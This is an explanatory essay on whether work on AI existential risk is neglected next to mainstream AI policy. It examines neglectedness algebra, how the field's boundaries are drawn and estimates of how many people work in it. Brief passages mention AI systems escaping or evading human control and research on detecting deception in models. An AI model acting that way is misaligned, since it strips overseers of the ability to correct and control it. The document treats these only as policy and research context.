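# How neglected is AI existential-risk work compared with mainstream AI policy?

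## Why people disagree about whether AI policy is crowded

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and of putting those decisions into effect through laws, technical standards, regulators, treaties and companies' own rules. Some people in the field want to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Most work on other issues, such as bias, privacy, jobs, copyright, competition, child safety, or getting hospitals and ministries to adopt the technology. People choosing a career or a grant often hear that existential-risk work is "neglected", meaning that it gets few people and little money, and that an extra person there therefore does unusual good.

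A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's time and money, covers most of the disagreement. Kirsten, a UK civil servant who then posted as Khorton, wrote that AI policy was "probably less neglected than you think it is". As evidence, Kirsten said that the UK government had more than 50 AI policy jobs, each of which drew 50 to 100 applicants when advertised, and that Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council was keen to fund research on the subject. Kirsten considered AI policy very important, but by then also very mainstream.

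Another member replied that most of those applicants probably had no interest in existential risk. Anyone who did and got one of the jobs would be among very few people in the world doing government AI policy with that danger in mind. The member said that "AI policy with an eye towards x risk reduction" was neglected, and that people who called "AI policy" neglected were using the short form, partly, the member hinted, for public relations reasons. The person who answered agreed that few civil servants were thinking about existential risk. They added that readers who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be several decades off might take comfort, because by then there would be hundreds of experts with decades of experience and no particular need for those readers to join them.

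The exchange probably dates from around 2020, judging by what it mentions. The Canadian council was a partner in a research initiative described in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom collaborate on responsible artificial intelligence* (February 2020), and it was still common to assume that AGI was several decades away. The figures are therefore old, and they were one official's estimate to begin with. Both sides' arguments are also dated. The British government has since adopted a national plan for AI and set up new units to carry it out, so 50 jobs is surely too low. It has also founded an AI Security Institute, which works partly on the loss of human control over AI, so the remark about civil servants is less true than it was.

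### The two kinds of work

AI existential-risk work is work meant to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Mainstream AI policy is all other work on how AI is governed.

Existential-risk work includes research and lobbying. The Alignment Project, which is backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, funds research on keeping AI systems to the goals people give them, on the premise that today's methods will probably not be good enough for future systems. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls for more people to persuade policymakers that a catastrophe may be only a few years away. It describes policymakers as still worried about the wrong risks.

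On the mainstream side, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, develops tools for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. In July 2025, the British government advertised for a "head of ventures" in its new sovereign AI unit, at a salary of up to £79,440. Sifted's *UK offers 'laughable' £80k salary for leading role in AI sovereignty plan* (2025) reported the tech industry's scorn for the pay. The job came out of the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which is about economic growth, better public services and easier planning permission for data centres. A headcount of mainstream AI policy would include both the rights assessor and the head of ventures, though they might well oppose each other on a given bill.

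Some jobs involve both kinds of work. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom advertised for research scientists and engineers to join a team at the AI Security Institute. A researcher there is a public employee who helps the government understand and regulate AI, which is what Kirsten was counting. The same researcher may spend much of the week on how people could lose control of advanced systems, which is what was counted in the reply. Whether such a person counts toward one total, the other or partly toward both depends on where one draws the boundary of the field.

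The two definitions also differ in type, which causes much of the disagreement. Existential-risk work is defined by its aim, and mainstream policy is whatever remains. Two officials could draft the same rule on testing AI models, one to protect consumers and the other because she fears extinction. Aims are hard to see from outside, and people sometimes hide them. *Best practices already exist*, another version of the 2026 essay on political will, describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately believe in existential risk but signed a joint document that named no risk at all. Anyone counting by publications would put that document under mainstream policy, while anyone counting by the signatories' beliefs would put it under existential-risk work.

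### Whose labels

People in the field have argued for years about what to call it. Older terms divided it into "short-term" and "long-term" work. *What are the most pressing issues in short-term AI policy?* (Eevee, 2020) gives fairness in the AI used by American health care as an example of short-term work. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch has pushed to replace "long-term AI risk" with "AI x-risk", because the problem is distinguished by the size of the stakes rather than a distant date. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could come within a few years has an obvious reason to agree.

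The work described as existential-risk work has also changed. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, used to concentrate on events that would kill everyone. According to the forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction*, they now pay much more attention to dangers such as extreme concentration of power, which they don't expect to cause extinction. If a handful of people used AI to rule permanently, humans would still control the future, though nearly all of them would have lost any say in it. A strict reading of the definition above would exclude work on this danger, while a generous reading would include it and make the field larger.

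Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus of attention. They regard much talk of superintelligence as technological determinism, because it treats the arrival of such systems as a given to which policy must adapt, when whether to build them is also a policy choice. They also distrust calculations that multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the result outweighs any harm to people now alive, however weak the basis for the 1%. They point out that such probabilities for AGI are personal judgements collected by polling experts and are not based on repeated trials.

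They claim that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because the concerns of these movements suit Silicon Valley. By their account, this leaves less attention for present harms. As evidence they cite grants by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and a fellowship it funded that placed a technology specialist with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. These cases show that the existential-risk side has money and access, but not that it has more of either than the rest of AI policy, which would take a count of both.

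The other claim is that human-rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then be unable to act together against an existential threat. If so, some of the people counted as working on mainstream AI policy are lowering existential risk without saying so or even intending to. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to catastrophe about as plausible as misaligned AI. They offer little evidence for that comparison, and they accept that their broader criticism, that longtermists overlook such indirect routes, needs empirical research. But even without the comparison, people who disagree about what could cause an existential catastrophe will disagree about how much work helps prevent one.

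### Why anyone compares

A person has one career at a time and a foundation has one budget, so both have to rank problems that nobody would otherwise compare. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good, publishes regularly on AI policy. Job seekers also make the comparison themselves, often with very little information. In the discussion under *FAQ UK Civil Service Job Applications*, one job seeker says that the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the Foreign Office seem especially influential but are also the most "crowded and competitive", and asks whether some lesser-known department does "neglected but important work".

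"Crowded" can mean either that jobs in AI policy are hard to get or that many people already work on the problem in question. A department can be hard to get into even if nobody there works on the problem an applicant cares about, and it can be short of applicants even if its subject is well covered.

What all these people want to know is the marginal value of their time or money: the good done by the next person or the next pound, as distinct from the average over everyone already at work. The two differ because of diminishing returns, which means that each addition usually achieves less than the one before. Public consultations show how this happens. Kirsten, who has reviewed responses to them for the UK government, gave more weight to novel and well-supported arguments and treated near-identical responses as a group. Suppose 400 people write in about AI and copyright. The first letter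 to make a good point may change the draft, and the 400th copy of it changes next to nothing, even if the 400 taken together accomplished a lot. (Other bodies, Kirsten warns, may give more weight to repetition.)

Suppose the 401st letter is the first to warn about losing control of AI. Kirsten's post would count it with the 400 earlier letters, while the reply would count it separately. Neither way of counting is careless. If officials can take in only so much about AI of any kind, the new letter competes with all the others for their attention. If instead they lack knowledge of this particular danger, it hardly competes at all.

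Mainstream AI policy covers many areas, and some receive little work. Eevee thought that the policy questions AI raises for international development were especially neglected. Existential-risk work is uneven as well. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that "an additional unit of effort" now does more good in advocacy than in research. The paper's other version, *Best practices already exist*, argues that extra advocacy should be unusually effective because that part of the field is about a hundredth as large as the movement that fought climate change. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from size alone. It also assumes that the climate campaign's methods work on AI. A field could also stay small because its methods fail and people leave.

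### Three questions in one

The forum exchange about whether AI policy is neglected mixes three questions, and the same person can give a different sort of answer to each without contradicting themselves.

To judge how much work is already being done, Kirsten counted jobs, while the person who replied guessed at motives. Both could be right, since 50 people may hold AI policy jobs while only two of them think about extinction. The number of jobs is a rough measure of effort even for present-day problems. In *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, complained that many policy teams in industry amount to a second line of brand defence behind the public relations department. On that view, many people can hold policy jobs while little work gets done on any problem. The formal measure of neglectedness turns the amount of existing work into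 a percentage, but somebody still has to decide what to count.

Neither writer considered how much one more worker would add, which is perhaps the largest gap in the exchange. An official who worries about extinction still spends most days on the minister's priorities, and a junior post in data protection may leave no room for anything else. Bloom's case for joining the AI Security Institute shows how much the answer can depend on circumstances. He expects governments to matter most if political will is high, because knowing which norms are good and how to regulate would then make a large difference, but he allows that this may be the less likely future. The value of an extra researcher on his team could therefore rise or fall sharply with public opinion, even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

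With 50 to 100 applicants, somebody will fill the post in any case, so a successful applicant contributes the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done. The reply is most persuasive when read as a claim about that difference. If the runner-up has no interest in existential risk and the post leaves some freedom, the difference could be large, however crowded AI policy is as a whole. The reassurance about hundreds of future experts suggests that one more worker matters less, because others will be ready when they are needed, but it assumes there are decades in which to train them. Those who share the 2026 essay's view that a catastrophe is plausible within a few years have to rely on people who are already in the job or can learn it quickly.

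## What neglectedness measures

When Kirsten wrote that AI policy was less neglected than people thought, "neglected" already had a technical meaning on that forum. The meaning came from charity research, where neglectedness is one of three terms in a calculation.

### From a checklist to a formula

Holden Karnofsky worked out the informal version around 2013 at GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar. GiveWell had until then favoured giving whose results it could be confident of, and it set up GiveWell Labs to explore other opportunities. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) announced that the project would compare whole causes instead of single charities, and that it expected to recommend causes with high potential for impact and little existing philanthropy. In another post from about that time, GiveWell said it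 would weigh an issue's importance, its tractability and its "room for more funding". According to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update* (2013), the project later became Open Philanthropy, the funder whose AI grants Müller and Spielkamp criticise.

This was a checklist and required no multiplication. It also looked at philanthropy in particular, so a subject could still have passed if few foundations funded it, even if governments employed thousands of people to work on it.

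Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the criteria exact definitions in late 2014. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *ITN framework* (short for importance, tractability and neglectedness), importance became scale, tractability became solvability, and what Karnofsky had called uncrowdedness became neglectedness. The entry also says the framework changed from comparing causes to comparing problems.

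80,000 Hours published its own account of the method in April 2016 and revised it in February 2017. It had previously scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1% from a slow one. The new definition made the mathematics clean, though 80,000 Hours admitted that assigning the scores was still difficult.

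### The three ratios

Each term is a ratio, and each answers a question of its own.

| Term | Ratio | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | How much good would solving the problem do? |
| Solvability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | What share of the problem would a doubling of resources solve? |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person | By what percentage does one more person increase the resources? |

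Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is good done ÷ extra person, the marginal value of a worker. The same ratios work for money, with "extra dollar" in place of "extra person".

Calculus gives the same result and shows where the percentage comes from. Let p(r) be the share of the problem that r workers solve, S the value of solving all of it, and R the number of workers today. One more worker then does an amount of good equal to

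S × p′(R)

where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at R, or roughly the share of the problem that the next worker solves. Neglectedness appears nowhere in this expression. It comes in only when one measures resources relative to today's total, by writing x = r/R, so that x is 1 now and 2 after a doubling. By the chain rule,

dp/dr = dp/dx × dx/dr = dp/dx × 1/R

and the marginal value becomes

S × dp/dx × 1/R.

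Here dp/dx, taken at x = 1, is solvability, and 1/R is neglectedness. In a field of 1,000 people, 1/R is 0.001, or 0.1%.

But dp/dx equals R × p′(R), so solvability also depends on the size of the field, R, and the two Rs cancel when solvability is multiplied by neglectedness. People can therefore use headcount alone to judge where they would do more good only if solvability is about the same across fields of different sizes, as it would be if progress grew with the logarithm of resources.

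Critics often say that the framework assumes diminishing returns. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, an unpolished forum draft from October 2025, uses the chain rule to argue that the underlying function can have any shape, including one where set-up costs make early effort unproductive. That seems right about the formula, but the draft attributes this flexibility to the neglectedness term, which has none. Adding one worker to R is an increase of 1/R whatever the shape of the curve, so the shape must affect solvability instead. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the headcount without considering solvability is assuming diminishing returns. In 2022 the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of further work. According to *ITN framework*, their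 version also covers constant and increasing returns.

### Two fields of different sizes

Suppose one field has 1,000 workers and another has 10,000. All the figures in this table are invented, and the units of good are arbitrary.

| | Smaller field | Larger field, same scale and solvability | Larger field, half the scale, four times the solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers today | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
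| Increase from one more worker | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of the problem that a doubling solves | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Share that one more worker solves | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Good done by one more worker | 100 | 10 | 20 |

With equal scale and solvability, one more person does ten times as much good in the smaller field. If the larger field is four times as solvable but has half the scale, an extra worker there does twice as much good, and the smaller field's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. An extra worker would do equal good in either field if the larger field's scale multiplied by its solvability were ten times that of the smaller field.

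(One new worker is of course nowhere near a doubling, and the table simply scales the doubling down in proportion. On a logarithmic curve where a doubling solves 10% of the problem, an increase of 0.1% solves about 0.014% of it, not 0.01%. The same correction applies to every field with that kind of curve, so it drops out of the comparison.)

In the formula, "equal solvability" means that 1,000 recruits to the smaller field would solve as large a share of their problem as 10,000 recruits to the larger field would of theirs. Someone who calls two problems equally tractable might mean only that one extra person would solve the same share of either. On that view, the larger field is ten times as solvable in the formula's terms, and the smaller field has no advantage. Treating the two as equally solvable on that basis and then multiplying by ten for neglectedness would count the difference in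 field size twice.

A reader's comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* illustrates this with a hypothetical drug that costs 1 billion dollars to create. If its backers have 10 million dollars, doubling their funding pays for another 1% of the work, but if they have 100 million, doubling it pays for another 10%. With the larger budget, solvability is ten times higher and neglectedness is ten times lower, so an extra dollar buys as much of the drug as before.

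80,000 Hours treats equal solvability as the normal case. The current edition of its career guide, *How to make a difference*, says that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. The guide's notes base this on a logarithmic relationship between effort and progress, which 80,000 Hours considers the most plausible but doesn't claim to have established.

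80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each term on a scale where every two points stand for a factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores two points higher on neglectedness than one with 10,000. But 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or fewer in the total score as a close call, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the difference is at least four points, a factor of a hundred. By that standard, a tenfold difference in headcount is too small to decide between two otherwise similar fields. So is the fivefold advantage in the last column of the table, which comes to about 1.4 points.

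### Whether to bother with the separate terms

John Halstead, then at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, asked in 2019 why anyone would calculate the three terms. Anyone who can fill them in can multiply them to estimate what another million dollars would achieve, and he argued that it would be quicker to estimate that directly. He cited Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. Halstead thought a donor could compare that figure with the cost of saving a life through a health charity without knowing what the world already spends on asteroids.

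Defenders of the framework reply that the separate terms are easier to estimate and check. Hardly anyone could say how much good $1,000 does in technical AI safety research, or recognise a wrong answer. More people could make a defensible guess at how good a solution would be, how far twice as many researchers would get, and how much funders spend now. As critics point out, both methods depend on the same unknown, which is how much work it would take to solve the problem, but dividing up the estimate still makes some mistakes easier to catch. If someone's figures imply that doubling a field would solve three times the whole problem, the mistake is obvious, whereas a mistake in a single figure for good done per dollar might go unnoticed.

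How often people can directly estimate what extra effort would achieve, as Halstead prefers, depends on the subject. 80,000 Hours also prefers direct estimates where good data exist, but says they are extremely hard to make for political advocacy and original research. AI governance consists largely of those two things. Halstead accepted that the framework could help when people had no idea what extra effort would achieve, but he objected to settling high-stakes decisions by adding up three scores.

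His own version keeps neglectedness for a first pass. One compares scale with existing resources, then asks whether anything else about the two problems, such as political opposition or the amount of coordination they require, could reverse the ranking. The answer is coarse, and Halstead thought that was as it should be. (Michael Plant, a philosopher, objected that anyone can make a problem look neglected by dividing it finely enough.)

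In *Against neglectedness* (2017), Sasha Cooper criticizes the algebra because the middle quantities cancel, so their real values make no difference to the answer and any other quantities could replace them. A problem that nobody has worked on produces a division by zero. The percentage also depends on what other people gave earlier. A gift of $100 on top of $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while a larger gift of $200 on top of $1 million is only a 0.02% increase.

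Most of these objections are weaker than Cooper thinks. Many sound calculations include quantities that cancel, and people choose them because they can estimate the ratios on either side, which they can't do for good done per dragon. The shrinking percentage would be a serious fault in a measure used alone, but in the full product solvability makes up for it whenever the later gift is as useful, as with the drug. Commenting on an early draft of the essay, 80,000 Hours made the related point that solvability is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that goes with a percentage change in another. On division by zero, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

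Some problems yield little benefit until they are completely solved, so the good done per percentage point solved means very little until the work is nearly finished. Cooper's examples are eliminating an infectious disease and getting "friendly AI" right, if any deviation from a perfect design could still be fatal. 80,000 Hours uses expected values instead, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. This suits existential risk fairly well because the risk is already a probability, though people may have no idea how much a given year's work reduces it.

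Cooper's strongest points are about how people use the idea of neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change cited the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. Cooper remarks that an entrepreneur would hardly see a large injection of cash into an area as a reason to stay out of it. Total spending also doesn't show what the money does. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Cooper found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which Cooper expected most effective altruists to regard as by far the most important near-term issue in the area. Climate campaigners for and against nuclear power all add to their field's resources, even if they cancel each other out, as the rights assessor and the head of ventures might in mainstream AI policy.

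### Problems, projects and people

Other critics accept the algebra but doubt that a whole problem is the right thing to assess. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, points out that donors usually choose between interventions, such as distributing deworming pills or lobbying for a particular immigration bill, rather than between causes. Scale, neglectedness and solvability describe problems, while an intervention is an attempted solution. Dickens regards the three factors as a proxy for marginal impact, useful for a rough overview of a cause, and would drop them once somebody knows enough to assess interventions directly. When he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, he put the most weight on its past results, the strength of the evidence, and how the effect of new money might compare with that of earlier money. Plant (2019), in the thesis chapter *Understanding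 and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, likewise draws only a slight distinction between ranking causes and evaluating interventions.

80,000 Hours agreed with much of this in the comments. It recommended cost-effectiveness estimates for established interventions, and more attention to the cause and the quality of the team when funding something new. But it added that donors support organisations, which may change their methods or move to a related problem, and that donors build up knowledge of a cause over the years. It thought this applied even more to careers.

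That seems right for somebody just entering AI governance. A researcher hired to work on one licensing proposal may see ministers abandon it within a year, but she keeps what she has learned about the field. Once she is choosing between job offers, Dickens's advice is better, because she can find out what each job involves and who would supervise her, and the number of people in the field adds little to that.

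Her skills matter too. The formula counts every extra person as the same amount of resource, which is reasonable for dollars but doubtful for workers. A field with plenty of lawyers and no engineers has a gap that its headcount doesn't show. Cooper also argues that small numbers of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. The same person might be exceptional in one field and ordinary in another, so Cooper would evaluate each person and cause together.

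A staff member at 80,000 Hours answered the criticism that the framework ignores the individual by pointing out that it already includes a score for personal fit, worth up to four points, or a factor of a hundred. Fit can therefore outweigh a tenfold difference in the size of two fields.

The same person suggested combining money and people in one total, as

resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

to allow for cases where funding grows faster than the workforce and each extra worker becomes more valuable. The formula does less than one might hope. If funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, an extra worker adds twice as much to the total. But the total has doubled too, so the worker's percentage contribution is what it was before. She does more good than before only if solvability has risen, meaning that a given percentage increase now solves more of the problem.

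### A filter or a term in a calculation

People use neglectedness both as a rule of thumb for deciding which causes to look into and as a multiplier alongside scale and solvability, and the two uses need different evidence. Supporters had often told Cooper that it was only a rule of thumb. Cooper thought that was partly true, but replied that 80,000 Hours would hardly make it a multiplier with the same weight as the other two factors if it were only a rule of thumb.

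Neglectedness is an early filter and can be rough. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem anyway. It also warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. For example, society may undervalue the people who would benefit, as 80,000 Hours thinks it does with future generations. But few people work on preventing ageing partly because many scientists believe it is very hard, which is a good reason to work on something else. Longtermists would count existential risk from AI among the problems society undervalues. Someone who shares Müller and Spielkamp's distrust of the probabilities might say that others have good reason not to work on it. A low headcount is compatible with both explanations, so it is only a reason to look more closely.

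The importance, tractability and neglectedness terms in a calculation must all describe the same problem. *ITN 201*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when estimating the investment in it. An estimate for AI would have this flaw if its stakes covered everything that could go wrong with the technology but its headcount covered only people who work on extinction.

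The calculation must also treat unintended help consistently. Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has counted only deliberate effort on the problem and has allowed for unintended help under solvability. Suppose Müller and Spielkamp are right that protecting human rights lowers existential risk. Human rights lawyers would still be left out of the headcount, but they may already have taken some of the best opportunities, so doubling deliberate effort would achieve less. An analyst who excludes the lawyers without lowering solvability will overstate what one more person adds.

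A bad count also matters much more in a calculation than in a filter. If the smaller field in the example actually had 3,000 workers, its advantage would drop from ten to about 3.3 in the simple case, and from five to about 1.7 in the other. Someone using neglectedness as a filter would probably still look more closely at the field.

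## Where to draw the boundary of the field

Michael Plant argues that anyone can make a problem look neglected by dividing it finely enough. In his example, plenty of money already goes to poor people, and he assumes that helping one of them does as much good as helping another. If someone picks out a single poor person, P, who receives no aid, and calls helping P a separate cause, that cause is wholly neglected, and any score that divides by existing resources becomes infinite. But giving a pound to P does no more good than giving it to another poor person.

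Few people would be misled by cause P, but the same step is harder to notice in AI. Fewer people work on existential risk than on AI policy as a whole, fewer still work on the loss of human control, and perhaps nobody works on how the Belgian senate should address the loss of human control. An advocate can make the cause sound more neglected by defining it more narrowly, even though the amount of work being done hasn't changed.

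### When a narrower field is a better bet

The formula from the previous section provides a test. Take a field of 1,000 workers and cut it down to a part that has 100. One more person now increases the workforce by 1% instead of 0.1%, so neglectedness rises tenfold. But solving the part does less good than solving the whole. If S is the scale of the whole problem, f is the share of it that lies in the part, and T is the solvability of both, one more worker in the part does an amount of good equal to

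f × S × T × 1/100

while one more worker in the field at large does

S × T × 1/1,000.

The part is therefore the better place to work only if f is more than a tenth. At exactly a tenth, the gain in neglectedness and the loss in scale cancel. If a million equally poor people share the available aid equally, cutting out P multiplies neglectedness by a million and divides scale by a million. (If P alone has had nothing, one would normally expect the first pound to do unusual good there. Plant rules that out by assumption.)

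A part of a field that passes the test may really be more promising than the rest. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours accepts that result but warns that comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and that a motivated person could exploit this. The warning applies to AI governance because existential risk is one part of the subject, picked out because some people think it matters most, while mainstream AI policy is everything else, including the least useful work. It would be fairer to compare existential risk with the best part of mainstream policy, which for Eevee might be AI in international development.

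People can also cheat by widening a problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* gives the example of a project to vaccinate 100 people. An advocate redefines the project to include another 100,000 people whom hardly anyone can reach because they live in a war zone. Scale rises about a thousandfold, but existing resources barely change because almost nobody was working in the war zone. Many estimators assume that problems seldom differ in solvability by more than a factor of 100, so they lower their solvability estimate by at most that much. The project now looks at least ten times as good as before, even though the next pound will go to the same 100 people.

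The guide warns of the same danger in estimates of the value of preparing for an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress in AI. If success includes the ideal use of resources beyond Earth, the stakes become astronomical whether or not anyone has a plan for that part. The guide recommends first deciding which work to count, then defining the problem as what that work could achieve and reducing the scale to match.

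### Does outside work substitute for inside work?

That remedy is easy to apply to poverty, because aid to one person does little for the next, so the problem can be divided by dividing up the people. Extinction risk can't be divided this way. A researcher who looks for signs of deception in AI models and an official who makes companies report accidents may both lower the same probability, and nobody can assign each of them a separate share of it. An advocate who counts only the dedicated workers but assigns them the whole risk sets f to 1, and so will always pass the one-tenth test.

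A person choosing where to work needs to know whether people outside the boundary are already doing some of what she would do. One test is to imagine that the outside work doubled and ask how that would change the value of the next person inside. Doubling the number of copyright lawyers would leave a specialist in loss of control about as useful as before, unless both were competing for the same minister's attention. But if twice as many officials were checking whether AI companies protect their models from theft, a newcomer who wanted to do that work because of existential risk would find many of the best openings gone. An accurate count has to include those officials because they do the work she would have done, whatever they think about extinction.

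Work outside the field can also make work inside it more valuable. If inspectors have legal powers but no good tests, for example, doubling their number would make a test designer's work more valuable, even though "AI policy" had become more crowded.

Some work on a well-known problem can still be neglected. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of foods that people could produce without sunlight, which would be extremely useful in a nuclear winter but receive far less attention than nuclear war itself. Doubling the number of arms-control diplomats would not develop any of these foods. It might make war less likely, and halving the chance of war would roughly halve the value of having the foods, but the easy research would still need to be done. Similarly, the case for calling AI existential-risk work neglected is stronger the less that work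 overlaps with mainstream AI policy.

### Effective resources

Most real cases fall only partly within the field, and one way to count them is to weight each worker by how much their work lowers AI existential risk. A typical person who works full-time on that risk has a weight of 1. Someone whose work lowers it a twentieth as much has a weight of 0.05, and someone whose work has no effect on it has a weight of zero. The sum of the weights is the field's effective resources.

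In the table below, the figure of 1,100 dedicated workers is close to a recent estimate, but the figure of 10,000 mainstream workers and all the weights are invented.

| Weight of a mainstream worker | Effective resources | Increase from one more dedicated worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.091% |
| 0.05 | 1,100 + 500 = 1,600 | 0.063% |
| 0.3 | 1,100 + 3,000 = 4,100 | 0.024% |

Much of the forum disagreement between Kirsten and the person who replied depends on this weight. Kirsten counted government AI jobs as though each had a weight near 1, while the other person treated most of them as though their weight was near zero. Neither gave a reason for a particular number. A low weight can still matter if it applies to enough people. At 0.05, the mainstream workers in the table add almost half as much as the entire dedicated field.

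Changing the count should not change the final answer, provided that solvability changes with it, as with the human rights lawyers in the previous section. 80,000 Hours accepts that a weighted total should give roughly the same result as its own count of deliberate effort, if the analyst uses the weighted total for both neglectedness and solvability.

If doubling the effective total in the last row of the table, by adding 4,100 dedicated workers, would solve 10% of the problem, then adding only 1,100 would solve about 2.7%, assuming progress is proportional over that range. Either count implies that one more worker solves about 0.0024% of the problem (10% × 1/4,100 or 2.7% × 1/1,100). Combining the 10% from one count with the 1,100 from the other gives 0.0091%, nearly four times the correct figure.

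An average weight also doesn't show who is doing the useful work. Ten thousand people weighted at 0.05 each add as much to the field as 500 weighted at 1 and 9,500 at zero. The difference doesn't matter to a funder estimating the size of the field, but it matters a lot to a job seeker, because in the second case 500 mainstream jobs are as good as any dedicated one and worth identifying. Plant's chapter, *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, describes how people miss such jobs. They sort the world into causes, look briefly for the best thing in each, discard the causes where they found nothing, and then have no reason to look there again. He argues that when people rank two causes, they are comparing the best solutions anyone has thought of for each. If so, a person who rejects mainstream AI policy because its average weight is low has compared averages instead of the best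 options.

Adding up weights also treats all workers as substitutes for one another, to different degrees. If returns diminish, each extra mainstream worker then makes a dedicated one less valuable. But the inspectors who needed better tests make dedicated workers more valuable, and no positive weight can represent that effect.

### Hilton's strict line

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), Benjamin Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, counts researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. It gives nearly everyone else a weight of zero, including people still training for such work and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might happen to use. It also excludes people who try to prevent war between great powers or to improve how institutions make decisions,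 though either might affect the risk from AI.

In a forum discussion the year before, someone asked why so few people worked on the problem after a decade of attention. Hilton replied that he was being strict, and wouldn't even count the time he spent writing 80,000 Hours' long article about it. He counted only work on existential safety, not broader AI ethics or AI safety, because he saw reasons to think much of the broader work wasn't very relevant to existential risk. He contrasted this with biosecurity, where a lot of policy work on major pandemics also helps against a pandemic that could end civilisation.

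The contrast is a claim about substitution, and it makes sense. Disease surveillance, vaccine factories and laboratory safety rules help against both bad and catastrophic outbreaks. A rule that makes a bank explain why its software refused a loan has no obvious use against an AI system that has escaped human control. But in his later note on method, Hilton concedes more than he did in his forum reply. He writes that much of the wider work on AI ethics and safety does seem relevant to existential risk, which makes the estimate difficult, and that he excluded this work because it is indirect. The exclusion is defensible under 80,000 Hours' method, as long as anyone using the estimate lowers solvability to match.

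Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, draw the boundary more narrowly. They count only work on giving AI systems the right goals as direct. They treat capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, and research on controlling AI systems that may not share their developers' goals as indirect, so the governance researchers whom Hilton counted as direct would be excluded. They don't mean this as an insult, and point out that neither of them works on alignment. Their boundary is suited to showing how few people do one technical job, which is a different question from the one that concerns a reader interested in governance.

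The problem that 80,000 Hours describes has also changed. Zershaaneh explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that the organisation has replaced its 2022 article, which treated power-seeking AI as the main concern among several, with one entirely about that risk. Anyone who combines Hilton's headcount with the newer article's account of the stakes is drawing a wider boundary around the workers than around the problem.

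Hilton based one of his three underlying estimates on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the AI safety community. Rice, who developed it, describes a listing as mostly "a sociological indication" that someone is associated with that community and claims to work on safety. A listing involves no judgement that the work makes AI safer. A count drawn from this database will tend to miss people who do similar work in a ministry or a standards body and have never heard of the community.

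### Laws that move the line

The distinction between AI and biosecurity is less sharp now than when Hilton drew it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, whose list of these risks includes loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces these duties, has been able to fine companies that breach them.

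California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Its definition of such risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, including those in which a model evades its developer's control.

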